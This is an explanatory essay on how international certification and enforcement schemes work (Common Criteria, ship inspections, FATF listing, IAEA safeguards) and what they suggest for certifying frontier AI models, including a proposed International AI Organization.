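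Countries have evidently found it easier to agree on how to test than to rely on each other's tests. China has adopted the Common Criteria text as a national standard but has not joined the worldwide agreement, so China and the agreement's members do not have to accept each other's certificates. Russia and Brazil have not joined either.

Some members have also stopped issuing certificates, including Britain in 2019 and New Zealand in 2021. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and that British companies had shown little demand for it. Both countries still accept other members' certificates, as do the five countries that joined in 2024 and 2025 (Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus). A country that only accepts certificates benefits from other countries' laboratories without paying for its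 own, but it has less influence over how they test.

Demand for certification is stronger in the United States, where government policy requires agencies to choose from NIAP's list when they buy commercial products for national security systems. The requirement covers only one kind of buyer, but that buyer is large enough that companies such as Apple submit their products for laboratory evaluation.

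### A certificate for a product under attack

In February 2024, NIAP certified two products from the American company Ivanti when hackers were already exploiting them. Connect Secure lets employees reach their office network remotely, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices may join a network.

The laboratory searched for known vulnerabilities in early October 2023 and finished its reports on 15 December. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti made two serious flaws public. Nine days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to act against them immediately. The laboratory searched again on 6 February and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw two days later and then issued replacement patches, because attackers were getting around the earlier ones. NIAP certified both products on 23 February.

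NIAP's policy ruled out certifying a product with known security vulnerabilities. But its procedures did not require officials to look for flaws disclosed after the laboratory's last search, and the officials told the Inspector General that they had not known about the fifth. The Inspector General's staff alerted them in May 2024. Both products were still on the list at the end of July 2025. The NSA officials in charge said this was because NIAP had no policy for removing a product when new vulnerabilities were found.

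NIAP has since tightened its rules. A laboratory must now search for vulnerabilities no more than 30 days before NIAP lists the product, and must submit a plan if the manufacturer cannot fix a crucial one in time, according to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*. That limit alone would not have revealed Ivanti's fifth flaw, since the laboratory last searched 17 days before the certification. The Inspector General wanted NIAP officials to make a further search themselves. In September 2025, only one of the Inspector General's six recommendations was closed; NIAP and the NSA had agreed to act on four but had not finished, and one was still in dispute.

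### Does it reward paperwork?

Critics of the Common Criteria argue that it rewards good documentation more than good security. Laboratories' advice and practice partly support this criticism. QIMA tells manufacturers that the quality of their documents makes the biggest practical difference, because gaps lead to findings and extra work. In the iPhone's evaluation, the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities mainly by searching public databases and scanning for open ports, which would not reveal a flaw that only a skilled attacker could find.

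Manufacturers have also had considerable freedom over what the laboratory tests. The Inspector General gives the example of a network device that can also provide secure remote access. The manufacturer and the laboratory could choose to test only one of these uses, and NIAP's list did not make clear to buyers which features had not been evaluated. Since February 2025, NIAP has required protection profiles to include a product's core function, the main purpose for which the manufacturer markets it (atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*). Canada has a similar rule for evaluations that do not use a profile.

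Defenders reply that certification was never meant to guarantee more than the certificate states. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that independent testing gave agencies confidence that the tested features would work as the manufacturer claimed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* recommends certified products because accredited laboratories have verified the claims made about them and because using such products reduces the risk of a breach. It also warns that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. Reviewing documents is useful too, since evaluators can hardly find a mistake in a design they have never seen. For products such as bank cards, higher-level evaluations also include serious attempts by specialists to break into the chip.

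The defence is fair for a buyer who reads the security target, but NIAP's list encouraged agencies to treat certification as a yes-or-no answer. The criticism is therefore strongest for complex products that receive cheap, shallow evaluations, the kind that all members recognise. Frontier models are even more complex, and an international scheme for them would face the same pressure to settle for checks that every member's laboratories can reproduce.

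### How long a certificate lasts

A Common Criteria certificate stays on the international list for five years. The United States has a shorter period and reviews its certificates after two years, according to Apple's *Common Criteria (CC) certification status information*. A certificate can therefore remain valid long after the manufacturer has replaced the version it describes.

If an iPhone owner installs an update that fixes a security flaw, the phone becomes safer but no longer runs the certified version. Manufacturers can ask for "assurance maintenance", in which they describe the changes and the scheme decides whether the certificate can cover the new version. Small changes need only a limited review, while major ones need a new evaluation.

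For conventional software, an engineer can often show that an update to the calendar did not affect the encryption. An AI developer would find this much harder, because further training adjusts numbers that the model uses for many tasks. Training meant to improve a model's coding could also affect its hacking ability or its willingness to refuse dangerous requests. An assessor would have to repeat the tests to find out, even if the developer expected no such effect.

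### Certifying a model that changes every month

The iPhone evaluation took about eight months from the first test to the certificate. At that speed, the certified version of an AI model updated monthly would be about eight versions old when the certificate was issued. The rule that only released products qualify would also be a problem, because governments want to know about dangerous capabilities before the public can use them.

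Agreeing on the tests beforehand could save an AI scheme time. A protection profile for frontier models would list the threats that every evaluation must cover, so a developer could not leave out hacking the way Apple's security target left out iCloud. The laboratory could then run the same automated tests on each update and call in human experts only when a result changed by more than an agreed amount. Europe already has a standard for fixed-time evaluations (iTeh Standards, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, 2022). A time limit makes the delay predictable, though evaluators may miss problems they don't have time to look for.

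A certificate for the developer's management system could cover the period between tests. It would show that the company had a procedure for deciding when an update needed a new evaluation, and auditors could check whether the company had followed that procedure. This would be a better use of ISO/IEC 42001 than treating it as evidence about the model. But auditors would need access to the company's records of model changes. Otherwise, the company could hide an important update from them, as PIP hid its industrial silicone.

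The Ivanti case suggests that withdrawing certificates needs as much attention as granting them. An AI certificate could expire after a few months, or as soon as the developer replaced the model, and a public register could show which versions were still covered. The issuing body would also need written authority to suspend a certificate within days of learning about a serious flaw, and someone whose job was to look for reports of such flaws.

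This leaves open how large a change must be before the old certificate stops applying. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts certain changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The exemption works best for systems whose changes are predictable. The developer of a frontier model would know most about a change and would have a commercial reason to call it minor. A strict threshold could send every monthly update back to the laboratory, while a loose one could keep a certificate in force for a model that behaves quite differently from the one tested.

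## Enforcement in shipping, finance and nuclear safeguards

Withdrawing a certificate achieves little unless someone then treats its holder differently. In aviation, the countries that control access to valuable routes do this. In shipping, port officials can stop a ship from leaving. In finance, banks become wary of customers in countries that appear on a list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants, has to take its worst cases to the UN Security Council.

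### Flags and surveyors of the owner's choice

A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country willing to take it. That country, called the flag state, must make sure the ship meets the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. Some registers attract foreign owners with low taxes and light supervision. According to the European Commission's *On the safety of the seaborne oil trade* (2000), the IMO had no proper way to verify how countries applied its rules and no power to police them. The IMO now audits its members, somewhat as ICAO does, but it still has no power to stop a ship.

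Flag states leave much of the checking to classification societies, private organisations that write technical standards for ships, survey them and issue certificates. The major societies cover more than 90 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to the European Commission's *Classification Societies*. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, just as a device manufacturer chooses its notified body. In 2000 the Commission worried that societies were competing hard for clients and that owners were increasingly switching between them, a practice called "class-hopping".

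### The sinking of the Erika

The 24-year-old oil tanker Erika had passed its checks before it broke up in bad weather off Brittany on 12 December 1999 with about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. The oil polluted some 400 kilometres of coast. The ship flew the Maltese flag. A company registered in Malta owned it, a Bahamian company managed its business, another company handled its maintenance, and the Italian classification society RINA surveyed it, according to a case summary in the CML-CMI Database.

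The ship's statutory certificates were in order, and it had completed a five-year survey the year before. Port inspectors had examined it in May 1999 and found no deficiencies. The oil company Total, which chartered it, had also found it suitable. The port inspectors had the best excuse, because they board ships during loading or unloading, when they can see little of the tanks and almost nothing of the hull below the waterline.

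RINA's surveyors could look inside the steel structure. According to the maritime insurer ITIC, experts concluded that the corrosion was far beyond what a classification society should accept and that RINA should have been able to detect it in its 1999 surveys. The French courts also criticised Total, finding that a proper inspection under Total's own procedures would have shown that the tanker was unfit for the Atlantic in the stormy season.

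According to the international compensation funds for oil spills (IOPC Funds, 2019), France's highest court upheld the criminal convictions of RINA, Total, the owner's representative and the head of the maintenance company in September 2012. RINA paid €35.8 million towards damages of roughly €500 million. This was a much harsher result than TÜV Rheinland faced over PIP's breast implants, but it came almost 13 years after the ship sank.

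### How ports select, detain and ban ships

Port inspections provide a second check that the shipowner neither chooses nor controls. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding, 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada share inspection results and follow common procedures. Russia is also a member, but the others suspended it in 2022. The memorandum is an administrative agreement, though EU law makes its main rules binding on EU countries.

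A shared database gives every visiting ship a high, standard or low risk profile and updates it daily. The profile depends on the ship's type, age and flag, the records of its operating company and classification society, and any faults or detentions in the previous 36 months. Owners with good records lose less time to inspectors because lower-risk ships are due for inspection less often. *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 1 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) regulations* (2021), guidance from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, gives the interval between inspections as six months for high-risk ships, 12 months for standard-risk ships and 36 months for low-risk ships.

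Inspectors first check the ship's certificates and look around it, including the engine room and the crew's quarters. If they see signs of a problem, they inspect the ship in more detail. They detain the ship if its faults are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, normally until the owner fixes them. The owner pays for the inspection and earns nothing from the ship while it is detained.

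Repeated detentions lead to a ban from every port in the region. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least 12. A third lasts at least 24 months, and the authorities lift it only if the ship's flag and operator are well rated and its certificates come from a society the EU recognises. After that, one more detention bans the ship permanently. Selling the ship or registering it elsewhere does not end a ban. The EU amended its own version of these rules in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Port State control* (2024).

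Ship bans are rare. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one fault in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times, and the authorities issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.18 per cent, up from 2.99 per cent in 2019. The organisation worries that standards are slipping, though it found no particular area of the rules that explains the rise. Inspectors may also have become stricter or better at choosing which ships to board.

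The system depends on ships coming into port. Some substandard vessels now pass along European coasts without stopping, so port inspectors are least likely to see the ships most determined to avoid the rules. Port authorities also report more false flags and forged certificates.

### How flags are ranked

The Paris MoU also ranks flag states on a white, grey or black list, using three years of inspections. It starts from an allowable detention rate of 7 per cent and adds a margin for chance. For a flag whose ships have had N inspections, the limits are:

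black limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

white limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list. The rest are grey, and the Paris MoU does not rank flags with fewer than 30 inspections. These are some results for 2023 to 2025:

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
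|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 103.9 | 140.0 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 368.9 | 433.4 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 8.6 | 22.0 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4.2 | 15.1 | Black |

South Korea has a lower detention rate than Panama but a worse colour. It had only 219 inspections, so chance could have affected its rate more, and one detention fewer would have put it on the white list. Panama's rate is well above the regional average of about 4 per cent, but the formula compares it with 7 per cent. A white flag therefore means that a fleet is reliably better than a fairly generous limit, which is probably less than many readers of the list assume. There were 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black.

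A bad colour rating from the Paris MoU raises the risk profile of every ship under the flag, which gives careful owners a reason to leave a careless register. The Paris MoU rates classification societies with the same formula but stricter limits. If an AI body published each assessor's record in this way, developers would find it harder to choose a lenient assessor unnoticed. But the formula could separate bad assessors from unlucky ones only with far more assessments than the few frontier developers are likely to produce.

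### Do port inspections prevent accidents?

There is some evidence that port state control inspections affect the risk of accidents. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections over six years with accident records. They measured an effect on the probability of a very serious accident, but could not measure one for less serious accidents. This is better evidence than ICAO has for its audits, because it compares individual ships instead of worldwide totals.

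Inspectors seem less good at choosing which ships to inspect. In *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, Heij and Knapp (2019) found very little correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. The faults that get a ship detained, such as defective fire doors, may be poor predictors of whether its crew will run it aground. Heij and Knapp recommend selecting ships based on past incidents as well as past detentions.

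*Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests* (Knapp and van de Velden, 2024) used 790,000 inspections from around the world. It found that more than 70 per cent of the ships that had serious or very serious incidents in 2020 and 2021 had not been inspected, and only 2.5 per cent had been detained. The uninspected share may be high partly because the figures cover the pandemic, when inspections in the Paris region fell by about a quarter in a single year. Inspections may also have prevented incidents, which the count would not include. These factors less readily explain the low share of detentions.

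### The Financial Action Task Force's two sets of marks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the world's rules against money laundering and terrorist financing without a treaty or the power to impose fines. The G7 governments created it in 1989. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised, most through regional bodies modelled on it, to follow its 40 Recommendations.

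Officials from other governments review each country in turn. They read its laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing police, regulators and banks, and write a report that the members debate. The country receives two sets of ratings.

The first, for technical compliance, records whether the necessary laws and institutions exist. Each of the 40 Recommendations gets one of four ratings, from compliant to non-compliant. The second is for effectiveness, with ratings from high to low on eleven outcomes:

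- Two concern the system as a whole. The country should understand its risks and coordinate its response, and it should cooperate with other countries.
- Three concern prevention. Supervisors should make banks take precautions, other businesses such as casinos and estate agents should do the same, and criminals should not be able to hide behind companies and trusts.
- Three concern money laundering. The authorities should use financial intelligence, prosecute launderers and confiscate their money.
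- Three concern terrorism and weapons. The authorities should prosecute those who finance terrorism, cut off terrorists' funds and block money for weapons of mass destruction.

A law requiring banks to report suspicious transfers would help a country's technical compliance marks, but its effectiveness marks should suffer if the police never opened the reports. Like ICAO, FATF has found gaps between the two. In a 2022 review, it reported that countries' technical compliance had reached 76 per cent, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that many still struggled to produce results.

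### How a country gets on and off the grey list

Countries with very poor marks usually have a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list them. Its "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under its supervision. Its "black list" names the worst cases, and FATF asks all countries to treat these with special caution or to take countermeasures. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022.

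South Africa's case shows how the two sets of ratings work. A review published in 2021 found weaknesses on 20 of the 40 Recommendations and on all eleven outcomes. In December 2022, Parliament hurriedly passed two laws that fixed most of the technical faults. FATF still put the country on the grey list in February 2023, mainly because the authorities could not yet show enough results, such as investigations of complex money laundering.

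To leave the list, a government agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports on its progress up to three times a year. When FATF considers the plan substantially complete, it sends a team to check that the reforms are working and that the government intends to keep them. South Africa's plan had 22 items. The team visited in mid-2025, and FATF removed the country that October, after 32 months on the list.

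One strength of this procedure is its certainty. A finance minister knows what the country has to do and can tell parliament that foreign banks are waiting for it. An AI body could use the same kind of plan for a developer or regulator that failed an assessment. The plan would end with a visit, so that new paperwork alone would not be enough.

### What grey-listing does to capital flows

Many banks apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, although FATF does not ask them to. The EU largely copies FATF's lists into its own register of high-risk countries, and European banks must then examine dealings with those countries more closely. Banks also fear large fines for handling dirty money, and dropping a small foreign bank can be cheaper than investigating its customers. Banks therefore penalise listed countries through thousands of private decisions that no government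 has to coordinate.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold tried to measure the effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, so the researchers used a machine-learning method to select which differences to control for.

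They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For an economy of $100 billion, that is $7.6 billion. They also estimated the effect on each type of flow separately:

| Type of inflow | Estimated fall, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0% |
| Portfolio investment, such as shares and bonds | 2.9% |
| Other investment, such as bank loans | 3.6% |
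| All capital inflows | 7.6% |

These effects are probably too large to take literally. A government that fails to control money laundering may also be losing investors because of corruption or political trouble, and the method can only control for differences that someone has measured. A 2016 study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records of international payments instead. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. This suggests a smaller disruption, though it does not contradict the first study, which measured something different. Both studies support the view that a list can hurt a country without any formal sanction.

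Grey-listing a country harms ordinary people and businesses as well as the officials who caused the problem. Families may pay more to receive money from relatives abroad, and honest companies may lose their bank accounts. The government can do little to protect them, which is also why the list is so effective.

### Who had a say in the rules

Countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) complain mainly that others wrote the rules. Between 2000 and 2006, FATF blacklisted 23 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them FATF members. Regional bodies now take part in its meetings, but most of the countries they represent are not members themselves. For years South Africa was the only African member, although many African countries have been on the grey list.

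FATF has listed its own members too, including South Africa and Turkey. In 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial centres, and to give the poorest countries more time. But powerful members are less likely to be listed. In 2016 the United States received the lowest possible mark for preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, but stayed off the list because its other marks were good enough. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not then put it on either list, although Ukraine had asked it to. Members decide by consensus, which makes it difficult to list a country with influential allies.

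A small group of governments could start a similar list for AI quickly, and cloud companies, insurers or investors might act on it as banks do. But the precedent is awkward, because such a list would put the most pressure on countries that need foreign money or technology and the least on the few countries where frontier developers are based.

### How nuclear inspectors count uranium

The IAEA has its own inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards, a system of checks meant to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, voluntarily open only some of their civilian sites to safeguards. Other countries have long resented this inequality.

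Under IAEA safeguards, a government first declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant works, and then reports every significant change. Inspectors check the plant against its declared design, weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the operator's records. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

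The accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors find 518, they have to work out whether measurement errors could explain the 2-kilogram gap. They judge the gap's importance against a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a bomb. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction.

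Nuclear material accounts can only cover material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to buildings they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. It requires countries that sign to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, often within 24 hours.

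Countries feared that inspectors would learn industrial or military secrets, so the protocol allows "managed access". The host may cover equipment, turn off computer screens or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must still let them answer the question they came to investigate. For example, inspectors might wipe surfaces with a cloth and later test the cloth for uranium particles, without seeing the machine under the cover.

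### From the board to the Security Council

If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides what to do. In practice, the outgoing board gives 13 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, in the world and in each region, and the full membership elects the other 22. This keeps the countries with the most expertise and the largest nuclear industries on the board, and is a reason they accept its authority. It also means that countries with a strong interest in the outcome help decide it.

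The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can declare a country in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, a stronger penalty than any port or bank can impose. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and those five are also the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers.

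North Korea showed the limits of this procedure early on. Inspectors found inconsistencies in its nuclear accounts, and in 1993 it refused to let them into two suspected nuclear waste sites. The board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but did not impose sanctions. No one managed to make it explain the inconsistencies. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

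### Iran shuts out the inspectors

The board first reported Iran in 2006, over its failure to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared activities. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, so inspectors had lost some access before the events of 2025.

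Much of what followed appears in the IAEA's November 2026 report, as an Iranian news site published it in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The board found Iran in non-compliance |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacked nuclear sites, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks and then withdrew its inspectors |
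| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran declared the Cairo agreement void |
| 29 January 2026 | The IAEA warned that without information and access it could not rule out diversion |

A new war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites. In June the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

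The original finding concerned uranium traces that inspectors had found years earlier at places Iran had never declared, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. These places were separate from the bombed sites. Technical work can thus expose a false or incomplete declaration long after the event, but it could not make an unwilling government explain the traces.

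The inspectors last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. That contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it cannot confirm how much survived or where it all is. The estimate becomes less useful the longer inspectors are absent.

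Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. According to Libnanews (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

Inspectors entered the Bushehr power station in September 2026. They had no access elsewhere, and in November the IAEA repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran is building a bomb. Iran's ambassador argues that the military strikes made safe access impossible. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has proposed resuming its work in small steps. But the danger at damaged sites hardly explains why Iran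 has not sent the agency updated reports on its material.

Few expect the Security Council to act on the IAEA board's referral of Iran, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The resolution's sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, wanted to show that safeguards are not optional. The referral may still be useful as a formal record that other governments can cite when they impose their own sanctions.

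Israel attacked the day after the board's finding in June 2025, and that timing could also discourage other governments from cooperating with international inspectors. It doesn't prove that the finding caused the attack, but governments may now wonder who else will use the information they give inspectors.

The veto is an even greater problem for AI because the leading frontier developers are American and Chinese, and both governments have a veto. A body that depended on the Security Council could not enforce a finding against either country.

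### Why judging software is harder

Some political leaders want an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, but the IAEA's methods rely on physical facts about uranium. Removing 20 kilograms of uranium leaves a store 20 kilograms lighter, whereas copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Enriching more uranium also always requires a specialised plant, but a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost.

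Nuclear inspectors also agree on what they are measuring. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has the same properties in any country, and the IAEA can estimate roughly how many bombs a stockpile would make. An AI model, however, may fail a hacking test and pass it a month later because someone has given it better tools or instructions. Competent assessors could disagree about whether the model is dangerous, and a board would find it easier to vote along political lines when the experts are divided.

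Computer chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of them in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count chips and look for undeclared sites. This would help them find out who could train a large model, but not what the model could do. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

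Managed access would be easier to adopt. An assessor could test a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy, and the developer could hide trade secrets irrelevant to the test. Nuclear inspectors, however, can check for what a host has hidden, because uranium particles can stay on surfaces for years after the equipment is removed. A developer that kept a second, more dangerous model on another server might leave only computer logs as evidence, and it could delete them before the assessor arrived.

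## The proposal to certify countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries' laws and regulators. Certified countries would restrict their AI trade with uncertified countries. The organization could do most of its work without entering a company, whereas nuclear inspectors need access to the plants themselves. Frontier AI developers and their governments would be slow to grant similar access.

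The twelve authors, two of them from Microsoft, modelled the proposal on the regulation of aviation, shipping and finance. They left out military AI because they expected arms control to take much longer.

### Licences at home

The scheme starts with national law. As a first version of the standard, Trager and colleagues suggested that every certified country should license three things:

| Licence for | Suggested trigger | Main conditions |
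|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training | Tell the regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware; evaluate the model; guard it against copying and misuse |
| An AI company | Training above a set amount of computing | Show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before |
| A data centre | More than about 1,000 specialised chips | Account for every such chip it buys; turn away unlicensed customers; report large training runs |

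The licences reinforce each other. A developer that hid a training run from the regulator would still need a data centre, whose operator could lose its own licence for taking the job. The authors also wanted new liability laws, because they thought American law made it hard to sue over many of the harms AI could cause.

The standard would let developers evaluate their own models, so a country could be certified even if its regulator relied on company reports.

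### Auditing the regulator

The organisation would then check whether a country had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expected it to judge results as well as rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does. Judging results would matter most, since ICAO's audits show that governments improve their laws faster than their enforcement. Even a regulator that did well in this assessment could misjudge a particular AI model, as the US Federal Aviation Administration misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX.

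Countries that could not afford a regulator with the necessary skills could ask the organisation to monitor their AI companies, though they would still have to impose any penalties themselves. This would cost less than building an agency, and other countries might trust the results more.

### Trade as the penalty

Members would enforce the standard through their own trade laws. They would allow the import or sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The proposal suggests copying the "no undercut" policy in existing controls on weapons technology, which stops a buyer from going to another member after one has refused a sale.

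Some evidence supported the choice of trade. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that international treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims.

### Making enforcement a condition

Suppose a country lets its developers skip their safety tests and loses its certificate. France must decide whether to block that country's AI products, which would annoy French customers and invite retaliation. France would be just as safe if Japan and Brazil punished the country instead, so it is tempted to leave the job to them. If they reason the same way, nobody acts. This is the usual free-rider problem in enforcing international agreements.

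The strongest version of the proposal tries to shift the work of organising onto governments that want leniency. After some lead time, a country could keep its own certificate only if it had written the trade restrictions into its law. France's restrictions on an offending country, for example, would then apply automatically. A French government that wanted to spare the offender would have to persuade other members to change the rules, or break them and risk losing its own certificate.

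The proposal is clever, but it moves part of the problem elsewhere. A government can pass a ban and then tell its customs service not to enforce it. The organisation would have to notice this and withdraw that government's certificate too. If the lenient country were a large market, all the other members would then have to stop buying its AI, and they would hesitate for the same reasons as before, with much more at stake.

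Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the stronger version would take more political will to launch, and that the departure of one important country could set off a series of others. The agreement might then shrink to the weaker version, in which enforcement is optional, "if it survived at all".

### Would a country join?

The authors did not calculate who would join, but a rough example shows how much depends on the largest markets. Take a medium-sized country that earns $500 million a year in profit from selling AI products abroad and gains $200 million a year from using foreign AI. Complying with the standard costs it $200 million a year. If s is the certified bloc's share of the world market, the country's yearly gain from joining, in millions of dollars, is:

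gain = 500 × s − 200 − 200 × (1 − s)

A country that joins the bloc keeps the profit it would otherwise lose there, but it bears the cost of compliance and gives up foreign AI because it has to ban products from outside the bloc. If enforcement is optional and the country chooses not to ban anything, it keeps access to foreign AI.

The example bases market shares on private AI investment in 2022, which Trager and colleagues gave for 15 countries. The total was $87.0 billion, of which the United States had $47.4 billion and China $13.4 billion.

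| Countries in the bloc | Share of the 15-country total | Gain if enforcement is optional | Gain if enforcement is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 100% | +$300m | +$300m |
| All except China | 84.6% | +$223m | +$192m |
| All except the United States | 45.6% | +$28m | −$81m |
| All except both | 30.2% | −$49m | −$189m |

If every country takes part, joining is an easy decision. If the United States leaves, a country required to enforce the ban goes from a gain of $300 million to a loss of $81 million, because it must give up American AI. That country then has good reason to leave too, and its departure would make the bloc less valuable to the remaining members. If enforcement were optional, it would stay, but only by a narrow margin. This is the collapse into the weaker version that the paper warns about.

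The dollar amounts are invented, and investment is a poor measure of where customers are. The example also leaves out the safety benefits and the threat of losing access to chips. That threat could outweigh everything else for a country that wants to train its own models. But compulsory enforcement raises the share of the market the bloc needs from 40 to 57 per cent, and on the 2022 figures no bloc without the United States could reach that. The United States would have less reason to join, since it already has the largest market and few countries could manage without its models.

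### The board and the secrets

Countries would also care who ran the organisation. Trager and colleagues left open whether it should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership of governments and private groups. They doubted that the UN would work as well as it does for aviation, because the permanent members of the Security Council have more conflicting interests in AI.

The proposed board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and countries with and without frontier developers. It could reserve seats for whichever countries were most advanced at the time, as the nuclear agency's board does. Other ways to give powerful countries more influence are permanent seats, votes weighted by economic size, and decisions by consensus. The authors accepted that such arrangements would make the body somewhat less fair and legitimate, but thought that powerful countries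 might otherwise stay away.

The design protects trade secrets better than direct inspection would, because American officials would examine American developers and the international auditors would examine the officials. Changes to the standards could still reveal secrets. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should fall, but proposing a lower number would reveal to rivals that such a method existed.

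The organisation could limit sensitive briefings to a few staff under confidentiality agreements, as the nuclear agency does with intelligence reports. A government could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason. Other members would then have to trust the country whose companies were ahead, and the proposal concedes that this would be less persuasive.

### Can a border stop software?

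An import ban is easiest to enforce on physical goods that pass through a port. The proposal acknowledges that a ban on software would be harder to enforce and that controls would have to evolve, but how much harder depends on how the AI enters the country.

When people use a model over the internet, the model stays on the developer's servers. A government can order the developer to stop serving its citizens and fine it if it has offices or customers in the country. Users may disguise their location, but most businesses would probably comply.

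An uncertified model is harder to block if people can download it. Its weights, the numbers that make it work, are a file. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control over the weights once it publishes them, and that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints. A country could forbid its cloud companies to host an uncertified model, but it could hardly stop someone from running a copy on a private computer.

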